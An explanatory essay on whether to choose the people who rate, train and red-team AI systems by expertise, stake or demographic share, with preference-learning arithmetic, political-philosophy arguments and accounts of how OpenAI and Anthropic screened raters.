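# Choosing the people who give AI feedback by interest and expertise rather than demographics

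## How human judgments train and test AI systems

Human feedback is one of the main inputs companies use to build chatbots and other AI systems. Developers pay people to judge what a language model writes, then use those judgments to change the model. They also pay people to attack a model and report where it fails. A rater (many papers say annotator or labeler) is a person who scores, compares or labels text or model outputs, and the rater pool is everyone whose judgments enter one dataset or one evaluation. A developer can build that pool to mirror the population's mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities, or fill it with people who know the subject or people whom the answers will affect. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists raters' demographics and expertise among the decisions organizations make when they collect feedback,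 along with the choice between crowd workers and AI annotation and the rules for resolving disagreement. How much the choice of raters matters depends on how strongly their judgments influence the finished model.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a text. This model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing into internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, then use human comparisons of its answers to train it further.

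Preference data consists of many records, each showing which of two or more model answers a rater chose. One record comes from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the output of 21 models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. The first model replied "Jacob Zuma". The second named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, uses this pair as its running example.

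The record of a comparison holds the prompt, the answers and the winner, but usually not the reason for the choice. The winning answer correctly named Ramaphosa, but a rater who didn't know who governs South Africa might have picked it because it sounded careful. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training. The winner is also only the answer the rater preferred of those shown, and both may be wrong. Developers accept these limits because, as Lambert explains, people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one themselves.

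Next, the developer uses the preference data to train a reward model, which scores answers. It is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. In the last stage, the chatbot being trained writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its starting point. The raters are no longer involved at this stage, but their preferences influence replies to prompts they never saw.

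Direct preference optimization, a popular method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With AI-written feedback, a second model replaces the human rater, but somebody still chose the principles it applies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes this point about systems that use a written "constitution".

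Developers still use human raters even though AI judgments cost far less. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of one AI judgment at under a cent, but reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In mathematics and coding, an automatic checker can often replace both. Raters matter most for judging tone, safety, helpfulness, and advice whose quality depends on the person receiving it, because no such checker exists for these.

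### What a mixed pool teaches

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Training runs the formula backwards. The raters' choices are known, and the reward model, in the description given by *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), adjusts its win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data. If a share p of the raters prefers A, the matching gap is

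r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The share p is an average over the whole pool, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average the pooled win probability. The make-up of the pool therefore directly affects the reward.

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner has missed a tablet and asks a chatbot whether to take two tomorrow. Answer A is short and reassuring and says yes. Answer B is longer, warns against doubling the dose, and says when to call a pharmacist. Of the 100 raters who compare them, 90 are members of the general public, 63 of whom prefer A, and 10 are pharmacists, who all prefer B. Since 63% of all the raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score it higher than B by ln(0.63/0.37), or 0.53.

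Pharmacists could be given half the weight, either by counting their votes more heavily or by recruiting as many of them as of everyone else. The share for A would then be half of 70% plus half of 0%, which is 35%. The gap would be ln(0.35/0.65), or −0.62. The reward model would learn to score B higher because the balance of the pool had changed, even though nobody had changed their mind about either answer.

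| Weight on the pharmacists | Share preferring A | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 |
| 28.6% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |

The two sides balance when the pharmacists have two-sevenths of the weight, as when ten pharmacists all side with the minority of twenty-five members of the public who split 70 to 30. The arithmetic would be the same if the pharmacists were wrong, so the example shows that the choice of raters can determine what the system learns, but not which choice is better.

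A developer may never deliberately choose how much weight each group of raters gets. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models a preference dataset as drawing one rater at random for each comparison. Under that model, a group's weight depends on its share of the pool, so a group that makes up a tenth of the pool supplies about a tenth of the labels.

Training can also turn a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. Liu and colleagues' exact solution to the training problem with its drift penalty implies that training multiplies the odds of the model writing A instead of B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, and τ is set to 0.1 for illustration, a gap of +0.53 yields A about 200 times as often as B, and a gap of −0.62 yields B nearly 500 times as often as A. Real training only approximates this solution, and a reward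 model fitted to many thousands of comparisons will rarely reproduce the gap for any one pair exactly, but a 63–37 split among raters can still produce a model that writes the preferred answer far more than 63% of the time.

The ordinary formula also ignores who the rater was. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes every rater shares one underlying preference mechanism. Once the developer pools the choices, the fit describes an average rater who "does not correspond to any individual annotator", as *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences in how raters use rating scales, puts it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data, such as the fact that ten of the hundred raters were pharmacists. They prove that standard preference learning combines people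 across such differences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters place it above the others. The resulting score is hard to see as a neutral measure of what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects that reading outright, because the score depends on how the developer sampled the raters and fitted the model.

The pharmacist example is hypothetical, but specialists and general raters also disagree in real data. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those cases. These comparisons are probably easier than most, so the disagreement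 rate across the whole dataset is probably higher. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement because they train on individual comparisons, but did not train one to test this. The prediction is reasonable, though reward models also generalize across comparisons, so disagreements without a pattern could partly cancel out.

### Testing a model with people

Comparisons are used to test models as well as train them. Two models answer the same prompt, people pick the better answer, and the results over many prompts produce a ranking. The choice of raters can matter less for a ranking than for a single answer. In the MultiPref data, Jha found that expert labels and crowd labels put the six models in the same order, because most of the opposite verdicts cancelled out in the average. Such agreement is less likely with more models. Changing the pool of raters shifted each model's win rate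 by around two percentage points, and Jha estimates that a shift of that size would have an 86% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of ten.

Red teaming tests a model by recruiting a group of people, called a red team, to look for harmful or faulty behaviour before or after release. They write prompts meant to draw out a bad result, such as usable instructions for a weapon, and record what worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 mentions both general and specialist testers. Paid crowd workers do adversarial testing alongside preference selection and safety evaluation, and red teaming by outside experts is one source of evidence for the company's assessment of catastrophic risks. If ninety-nine testers find nothing and one chemist obtains a workable synthesis route, the model has failed the test, and averaging the hundred reports would hide the failure.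 A specialist minority too small to change a reward model much can still determine the result of a red-teaming exercise. A red team therefore needs somebody able to provoke and recognize each kind of failure.

### Demographic share, expertise and stake

Choosing people by demographic share means setting quotas, which are target shares of the pool for groups defined by traits such as age, sex, ethnicity or country. The usual method is stratified sampling, in which the researcher divides a population into groups and draws from each separately, so that every group's share is fixed in advance. Coyne distinguishes two aims a developer may have in doing this. One is a representative pool, which roughly matches the make-up of the population, and the other is a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences in any proportions.

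Expertise is knowledge that improves judgment on the question asked. It can come from training, work or lived experience, so a credential is neither necessary nor always enough. A heart surgeon has expertise in bypass operations but no particular expertise in whether a joke about a religious festival will offend people.

Stake is what a person stands to gain or lose from how the system behaves in a given use. Some writers call it interest, in the sense that a tenant has an interest in the terms of a lease. A person's stake depends on the use, so someone with a high stake in how a chatbot handles benefit claims may have none in how it writes computer code. The nearest idea in Coyne is that people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, which links stake to knowledge without equating them.

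The missed tablet example shows how much the three kinds of pool can differ. A pool of a hundred adults that mirrors the national population by age, sex and ethnicity will consist mostly of people who have never taken a blood thinner. A pool chosen for expertise will contain pharmacists and specialist nurses, and perhaps some patients who have managed the drug for twenty years. A pool chosen by stake will contain people who take the drug now, including one who started last week and knows almost nothing about it, and the daughter who fills her father's pill box. The new patient has a large stake but little expertise, a healthy pharmacist has expertise but little personal stake, and a healthy student who fills a quota for young men has neither on this question. The pools can also overlap, since a pharmacist who takes blood thinners could be in all three.

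They would also tend to notice different faults. The pharmacist can say whether the advice is correct. The new patient can better judge whether she could follow it late at night with nobody to ask, and the population sample best shows how an ordinary reader would react to the tone.

A developer can select people by expertise or interest and by demographics together. A stratified sample can draw separately from pharmacists, patients and carers, and then set shares for age or first language among the patients, since an answer that is clear to a fluent forty-year-old may confuse someone older who reads English with difficulty. The developer can also ask each group a different question, so that pharmacists judge only whether the advice is correct and patients judge only whether it is usable. Coyne recommends a similar division, with a separate process for each quality the developer wants, and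 would have people with the relevant knowledge judge whether a medication dose is accurate and a sample of the community judge whether a song lyric is offensive. The developer still has to combine the separate judgments into one score or decision, and Coyne leaves open how much each should count.

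## Arguments for choosing raters by knowledge, stake or population share

How much a rater's judgment should count depends on why the developer asked for it. A pharmacist who marks an answer as dangerous supplies information about a drug. An employee who marks an answer as too chatty applies the company's taste. When a sample of the public votes on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute, it does something closer to legislating. Coyne calls these roles evidence, extension and authority, and argues that each needs different raters, quality checks and ways of combining the results.

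### Three roles for raters

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The best raters are the people most likely to answer as the designers would, and a developer can reasonably drop those who often differ. The designers can overrule a rater who disagrees with them. Demographic balance has no value in itself here, and Coyne would expect a pool chosen this way to lean towards people who resemble AI designers.

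In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether a phrase is offensive. For facts, the developer should prefer subject experts and may exclude everyone else. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting, if each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. A bigger pool therefore helps only if its members tend to be right. If most people share a misconception, adding more of them can make the wrong answer look more certain.

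A developer who wants to learn a community's views can ask a few people who know local opinion well, but the default is to ask a representative sample. Disagreement within the sample is part of the result. If 30% of people find a phrase offensive, the developer wants to know that figure, and a majority vote would discard it.

In the authority role, a verdict counts because of who gave it. A lone paid annotator lacks that authority, but Coyne suggests that a randomly chosen, representative group could have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer has agreed to accept its decisions.

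| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' labels, or with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Agreement with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's opinions well | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the percentages |
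| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement | A fair rule, with majority vote as the starting point |

The usual measure of agreement is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which raters agree more than they would by chance. It is an imperfect check even on factual questions, because raters can share a mistake. Testing raters on questions with known answers is better where such questions exist.

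Coyne finds some mixtures of these roles incoherent. Authority and extension contradict each other, because a developer cannot treat raters as representatives of the public and also dismiss the ones who disagree with the company, since the raters' authority depends on their independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters must try to match both the designers' views and the truth. The two are compatible when the designers themselves want to get the facts right or follow community opinion, in which case they should choose raters who know the facts or that opinion. Evidence and authority mix more easily. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from political philosophy, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

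Muddled roles also damage the data. A rater told only that answers should be "harmless" may apply company policy, her own conscience or a guess about public opinion, and the dataset will mix all three without showing which she used. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. A company can also advertise that independent experts or members of the public shaped its model while it makes the final decisions itself. Some of the responsibility for any harm then seems to pass to people who had no power to prevent it.

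Coyne therefore wants a separate process for each quality, so that the developer can choose the right role for each. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because style has no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. A representative group decides whether the chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne holds that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This case probably needs splitting again. A representative group has some standing to decide whether the chatbot answers, but it has no special knowledge of the vote totals, so the content of any answer should rest on evidence.

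Separate processes cost more, and their results still have to be weighted. Coyne replies that any single reward score already contains an implicit weighting, and that developers can ask which of the three roles should settle that weighting. That is fair, but someone also has to assign the roles, and for now the developer does.

### Standpoint and group membership

Choosing raters by knowledge is simplest where a profession tests and licenses its members. No license covers the ability to recognize a coded insult, so developers who want that kind of knowledge often recruit members of the group the insult targets. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) support including marginalized people but argue that group membership is the wrong test.

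One argument for choosing raters by knowledge draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy with three main claims. A person's history and social situation affect what she is in a position to know. A standpoint is a set of concepts, habits of attention and skills of recognition that people achieve by examining a form of oppression together and resisting it. People who have achieved a standpoint often know more about that oppression than others do. This matters for recruitment because someone can belong to a marginalized group without having done this work, and an outsider can do it, though only by taking part in the inquiry with members of the group.

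Suppose a few raters in a hate speech project recognize a coded insult in a post and the others don't. A majority vote will label the post harmless. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this perspectival homogenization, which occurs when some step in building an AI system unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement. Majority voting removes the minority's judgment, averaging weakens it, and narrow recruitment can exclude it before rating begins. Hiring more people from the targeted group will not necessarily help, because the new raters may never have had the chance to develop the relevant knowledge. The developer could then still miss the insult while believing it had solved the problem.

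*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for documenting who labelled a dataset, gives examples that support choosing raters by demographics and others that support choosing them by experience. Women experience more sexual harassment online than men do, and among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse, so a rater's sex gives some indication of whether they will recognize it. Other relevant experience cuts across demographic groups. In one project, labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better-aligned hate speech models. In another, people with community ties in Chicago interpreted Twitter images from gang-involved young people very differently from graduate students of social work trained for the task. The Chicago raters knew the local language and gangs, though the difference alone does not prove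 the students wrong.

Expert knowledge can also lead raters to make mistakes. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than lay people to wrongly report that a text stated a particular medical relation. The experts already knew the relation was real and read it into the text. A developer who wants to know what a text says may therefore do better with careful lay readers.

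To find people who have achieved a standpoint, Fazelpour and Fleisher propose partnering with community leaders and experts, civil society organizations and advocacy groups. They claim only that this makes the pool more likely to include the right people. Such organizations have funders, rivals and settled positions, and their leaders may think differently from ordinary members. A developer could also pick the organizations friendliest to it. Recruiting through several organizations that disagree with one another would reduce this risk.

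It would also help to ask raters to justify their labels, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend. They do not think that every minority view deserves to be kept. If a rater explains where a coded insult comes from and how people use it, others can check the explanation. The developer has grounds to give a label less weight if the rater can offer only a bad argument for it.

### A say for the people affected

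Someone whose rent or medication depends on a chatbot's advice may deserve a say in how it behaves even if she has no expertise. Political philosophers call this idea the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Many people credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl.

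Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, asks who should belong to an electorate. Democracies cannot settle this by a vote, because they would need an electorate to hold one. Goodin argues that shared territory and history, the usual criteria, matter only because they tend to give people interlinked interests, so those interests should define the electorate. He prefers this test to the view that only people bound by a law should help to make it, because laws can also affect people they do not bind. For example, a national fishing quota binds only that nation's fishermen but also affects foreign fishermen.

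The principle is hard to apply because who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, which isn't known when the voters are chosen. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, this would give nearly everyone "a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts this as an ideal but, because it is unworkable, suggests that international law could compensate people for decisions in which they had no part.

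Almost anyone might use a general-purpose chatbot or deal with somebody who does, so a pool of everyone possibly affected is close to a sample of the whole population. Choosing raters by stake picks out a smaller group only after the developer has decided on a specific use. For a chatbot that advises on tenancy disputes, tenants and landlords have more at stake than homeowners with no property to let.

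Some people are also more affected than others. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. By a stake they mean an effect on how well someone's life goes, and strong feelings alone do not qualify. Equal votes, they argue, let a majority with little at stake impose a large loss on a minority. They support their proposal with a theorem, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let sᵢ be what person i gains if answer A wins instead of answer B, with a negative number if B is better for that person. Everyone votes for the answer that serves them better, and each vote has a weight equal to the size of sᵢ. Then

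weighted votes for A − weighted votes for B = Σ sᵢ

A wins exactly when it produces the greater total benefit. The paper's version also gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

In the missed tablet example, suppose 90 people who will never take a blood thinner have a stake of 1 each, and 63 of them prefer the short answer A while 27 prefer B. Ten patients with a stake of 10 each also prefer B. A wins by 63 to 37 if all votes count equally, but B wins by 127 to 63 if votes are weighted by stake.

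The theorem assumes that people vote in line with their interests. A patient who started the drug last week may well prefer a short, reassuring answer that wrongly tells her to double the dose, and counting her vote ten times would give her mistake ten times the weight. Her stake is a good reason to ask her whether the advice is usable, but not whether it is correct.

People with a stake may also be partial. *Including the Unaffected*, an essay by the political theorist Frazer, points out that courts choose judges and jurors because they have nothing to gain from the case. People with no interests or existing preferences in a dispute have no reason to favour either side, while the parties have to work at being fair. A pool of only tenants would probably favour the tenant on whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and a pool of only landlords would probably favour the landlord. Frazer wants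 unaffected people to join the affected ones, with their consent, but not to take over. A developer could follow this by asking tenants and landlords what an answer leaves out, then asking people who are neither to judge whether the corrected version is fair.

### The case for population shares

Choosing raters by knowledge or stake gives the developer wide discretion, because someone has to decide which knowledge counts and who has enough at stake. Anyone who dislikes the result can ask why these experts and patients were the right ones, and may not get a convincing answer.

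Demographic shares leave much less room for this, because an outsider can compare the ages and sexes in a rater pool with the census, whereas there is no comparable record of who is wise. Shares also limit capture, meaning control of the pool by people with their own agenda. When raters are chosen for expertise, designers can call the people who agree with them experts, and members of one profession may share the same training, commercial interests and blind spots. A pool that matches the population also has some claim to legitimacy, because it favours no group in advance and doesn't require raters to prove superior judgment. Coyne adds that fairness may require giving a small minority more influence than its numbers would bring.

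Philosophers have developed the argument further in debating epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Landa and Pevnick (2019) set out the two standard objections to it: people reasonably disagree about who is knowledgeable, and even a group that knows more may have biases that spoil its decisions.

*Why Not Epistocracy?* (Estlund, 2003) raises the second objection in its discussion of John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people govern wisely, but argues that educated people may also differ from everyone else in ways that cancel the benefit, for instance if most of them come from one class or race. Choosing a subset of the educated that matches the population by race, class and gender would not be enough, Estlund argues, because that group might still contain unusually many people with a prejudice that no survey can detect,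 or with a distorting trait that nobody has thought of. Because people can reasonably suspect this, and political power must be justifiable to all reasonable people, Estlund concludes that the extra votes are not justified.

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, use statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease, to illustrate the underlying statistical error. People who take statins can still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because those most at risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, if a developer chooses raters for political answers by testing their knowledge of current affairs, the top scorers may be committed partisans who follow the news to win arguments. Being informed might improve each rater's judgment, but the group might still judge worse than people who rarely read a newspaper.

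These arguments have limits when applied to raters. Ingham and Wiens rely on nobody being able to measure directly who votes correctly. But a developer can test candidate raters on cases with known answers, such as whether a dose is dangerous, and select those who perform best. The objection is much stronger for contested political and moral questions, where no such test exists. Even there, Ingham and Wiens conclude only that we have no reason to expect the selected group to do better, not that the general public would. Brennan (2018), in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, rejects the separate claim that unequal representation is unfair in itself, arguing that a concern for fair procedure does not lead to equal votes for everyone.

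The argument about hidden traits also counts against demographic quotas. A pool can match the census on age, sex and ethnicity and still consist of people who have spare time, a good internet connection and a tolerance for repetitive online work. A random draw would protect against traits that nobody has thought of, but filling quotas from a pool of volunteers does not. Recruitment by standpoint faces the same objection, because Estlund argues that the special insight of victims of injustice may come with damage that offsets it.

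Quotas also leave most of the developer's power in place. The company still writes the prompts and instructions and chooses which demographic traits to balance. A representative pool that only picks the better of two answers has little of a legislature's power. Outsiders can also check criteria other than demography. For example, a developer can publish a rule that half the pool must hold a pharmacist's licence or take the drug in question, though people may still dispute whether the rule is good.

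Demographics can still be defended on practical grounds as a quick stand-in for experience. Asking raters their age and sex takes seconds, while finding out what they have learned from their lives takes much longer. In his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that living close together was only ever a proxy for frequent, deep and wide-ranging dealings with one another. It was a good proxy when most dealings were local, but it has become a poor one. Likewise, a demographic trait is worth including in a sampling plan if it tracks the experience that matters for the task. Sex adds less information when a developer can ask raters directly whether they have ever been harassed online.

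Diversity also has a benefit that doesn't depend on what each person knows. Fazelpour and Fleisher review research showing that people in socially mixed groups expect disagreement, prepare more thoroughly and feel less pressure to conform. These gains arise when people talk to one another. Most raters work alone, so making the pool demographically mixed will largely fail to produce them.

### How much precision and balance quotas buy

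Sampling theory gives a more exact answer about the value of demographic shares. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the population's average rating of an answer. Divide the population into strata, such as age groups, and let stratum h have population share W_h, average rating μ_h and variance σ_h². The total variance then has two parts:

σ² = Σ W_h σ_h² + Σ W_h (μ_h − μ)²

The first part is disagreement within the strata, and the second is the difference between their averages. A simple random sample of n people from a large population estimates the average μ with variance σ²/n. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. This removes the second part, because chance no longer affects how many people come from each stratum. If R² is the share of the total variance that lies between strata, the variance of the estimate becomes

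(1 − R²) σ² / n

Stratifying by a trait that explains 2% of the variance in ratings therefore cuts the variance of the estimate by 2% and its standard error by about 1%. The developer could get the same precision by recruiting 102 people at random instead of 100. In the invented example of 90 members of the public and ten pharmacists, occupation explains about 19% of the variance, so stratifying by it improves precision as much as adding about 23 raters per hundred.

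A trait with an R² of 2% can still matter. For example, two groups might each make up half the population, with 57% of the first and 43% of the second preferring answer A. Group membership then explains just under 2% of the variance, yet the majorities of the two groups prefer different answers. If 80% of the raters come from the first group, the expected share for A is 54.2% instead of the true 50%. With 100 raters, that 4.2-point error is smaller than the standard error of 5 points. With 1,000 raters, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, but the recruitment error stays at 4.2.

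Quotas or reweighting would correct a skewed pool of raters. The statistical case for demographic balance therefore rests mostly on this correction, and that case gets stronger as the pool grows. It applies only when the developer wants a population average.

### Reaching a rare view

Precision about the average says nothing about whether a pool contains a particular view at all. If a share p of the population holds a view, the chance that at least one of n randomly drawn people holds it is

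1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of people hold a view, a random pool of 50 raters has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a pool of 150 has a 95% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 300 raters for a view held by 1% of people and about 3,000 for a view held by one person in a thousand.

Proportional quotas do little to improve these odds, and they make no difference if a view is spread evenly across the strata. If everyone who holds the 2% view belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, then a fifth of that group holds it. The chance of including the view in a pool of 50 then depends on how many places the group gets.

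| How the developer fills 50 places | Chance that at least one person holds the view |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole population | 64% |
| In proportion, with 5 places for the group | 67% |
| With 20 places for the group | 99% |

The large gain comes from recruiting more people from the group than its share of the population would supply, by a wide margin. Recruiting through a patients' association or a tenants' union is meant to do this, since a relevant view is likely to be common there. This approach requires knowing where to look. When nobody knows, other methods are needed to estimate what a pool has missed.

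### Averaged preferences and pooled findings

A view can be present in the pool and still have almost no effect on the model. If three of 150 raters know that doubling a missed dose is dangerous and choose answer B, while the other 147 prefer A by 70% to 30%, A's overall share is 68.6%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the three raters reduce the reward gap in favour of A only from 0.85 to 0.78. The reward model still learns to prefer A, the dangerous answer, even though the developer had a 95% chance of recruiting at least one person who knew the danger and recruited three.

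Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who sees that a model's output creates a subtle privacy risk, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues miss the risk. If the evaluators work separately and the majority decides, her warning looks like an outlier, and no one learns about the other datasets. Making the group more diverse would not solve this if her judgment could still be outvoted without anyone hearing her reasons.

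Red teams avoid this problem because the developer pools their findings, so one working attack is enough. The coverage formula therefore gives the red team's chance of success directly, after adjusting for testers who know a trick but don't think to try it. If 2% of people know the trick and each would try it half the time, 150 random testers have a 78% chance of finding the failure, while three specialists who all know it have an 88% chance.

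The comparison depends on the developer knowing which specialists to invite. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that red teaming for biological threats or health misinformation draws on several kinds of knowledge, including technical skill, experience of attacking systems, and an understanding of malicious or vulnerable users. A team of three chemists could easily miss a failure that a patient or a fraud investigator would find, so variety of knowledge matters more for a red team than matching the population.

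Pooling has a drawback, since one person can also be wrong. Somebody has to reproduce each reported attack and judge whether it is serious. Preference data usually can't be checked this way, because a click does not include a reason. A developer can add a check by asking raters with relevant knowledge for their reasons when they dissent, then showing those reasons to the other raters before they vote again. For safety-critical facts, the developer can also bypass the vote. An answer would then fail if a pharmacist found the dose dangerous and a second pharmacist confirmed it, however many other raters liked the answer.

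## How developers choose raters and red-teamers

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they found the people whose choices trained their early assistants. OpenAI tested candidates on how closely they agreed with its own researchers. Anthropic looked for people who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, and measured their agreement with its researchers only afterwards. Neither company set demographic quotas or listed training in a subject such as medicine or law among its criteria. Developers now commonly invite people onto red teams for their subject expertise, though they still publish little about them.

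### Agreement with researchers or good conversation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. As a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and marked the replies out of seven. They looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing score of six, then used their own judgment to make the final choice.

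Ouyang and colleagues also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team alert to the preferences of different demographic groups, but Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. They asked about knowledge instead, which suits a developer who wants raters to recognize insults. But candidates assessed themselves, and a person can feel comfortable judging insults against a group while missing most of them.

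Agreement with researchers is a good test only where the researchers are right. Suppose they pick the better of two answers 70% of the time on questions about drug interactions. A pharmacist who always picks the better one will agree with them 70% of the time and miss the 75% cutoff, while a candidate who makes exactly the same mistakes as the researchers will score 100%. OpenAI's screening drew on a wide range of requests, so the researchers' weakness in one subject would rarely have decided who got the job. For a specialized task, though, the same test could reject the people best able to do it.

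OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies, without screening them, to see whether other people would like the model's answers. Members of this group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors, so screening did not produce a more unanimous pool. It may have improved the pool in other ways, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test this directly by training a second model on the unscreened group's choices.

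*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic chose their raters. They began with experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of the most prolific had produced some 80% of the data, so the researchers assessed only those, mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. They kept working with those they liked and hired more people through Upwork after similarly light checks. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers. Reading samples of someone's writing was also easier than checking their labels.

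Anthropic mostly let these workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI wanted raters to extend its researchers' judgment, while Anthropic gave raters more room to use their own. Bai and colleagues later found that the workers' choices matched those of Anthropic researchers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They called this poor compared with similar projects, but they had never planned to use agreement as a filter, and they hoped a large and varied dataset would make up for the lack of checking.

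The workers were good conversationalists but weak fact-checkers. Although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anyone could have caught that error by clicking the links, so the workers would have been even more likely to miss one that takes a pharmacist's knowledge to notice.

The concentration of work also matters for quotas. A developer could recruit hundreds of workers in perfect demographic proportion, but if 20 of them produce 80% of the data, the model will still be trained mainly on those 20 people's choices. A quota would have to apply to the number of comparisons from each group as well as the number of people.

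OpenAI's approach is closer to what became the norm. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey of the method, lists two standard criteria for screening raters: agreement with other raters and agreement with experts. Screening for agreement with other raters removes careless people, but also people who are right about something the others missed.

### The reasons behind 103 datasets

Companies seldom release enough detail for anyone to count how often they use each criterion, but academic researchers release more. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets in which people or online platforms had rated the quality of arguments, such as how logical or persuasive they were. Like preference data, these ratings mix matters of fact with matters of taste. In 85 of the datasets, people labelled at least part of the data, and the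 review recorded why the datasets' creators chose those people.

| Reason for choosing the raters | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| Students, or people who were available | 22 |
| Agreement with experts | 18 |
| Expertise | 16 |
| Command of the language | 16 |
| Passing checks for reliable work | 11 |
| Good results on earlier tasks | 8 |
| Level of education | 5 |
| A sample balanced on some characteristic | 5 |
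| Agreement with fellow raters | 3 |

Some datasets count under more than one reason. Expertise and agreement with experts are both far more common than demographic balance, but the most common entry is students, whom Romberg and colleagues suspect the creators often picked because they were available. "Expertise" also tends to have a narrow meaning here. More than half of the hand-labelled datasets relied at least partly on in-house raters, typically students and researchers with a background in computing or computational linguistics.

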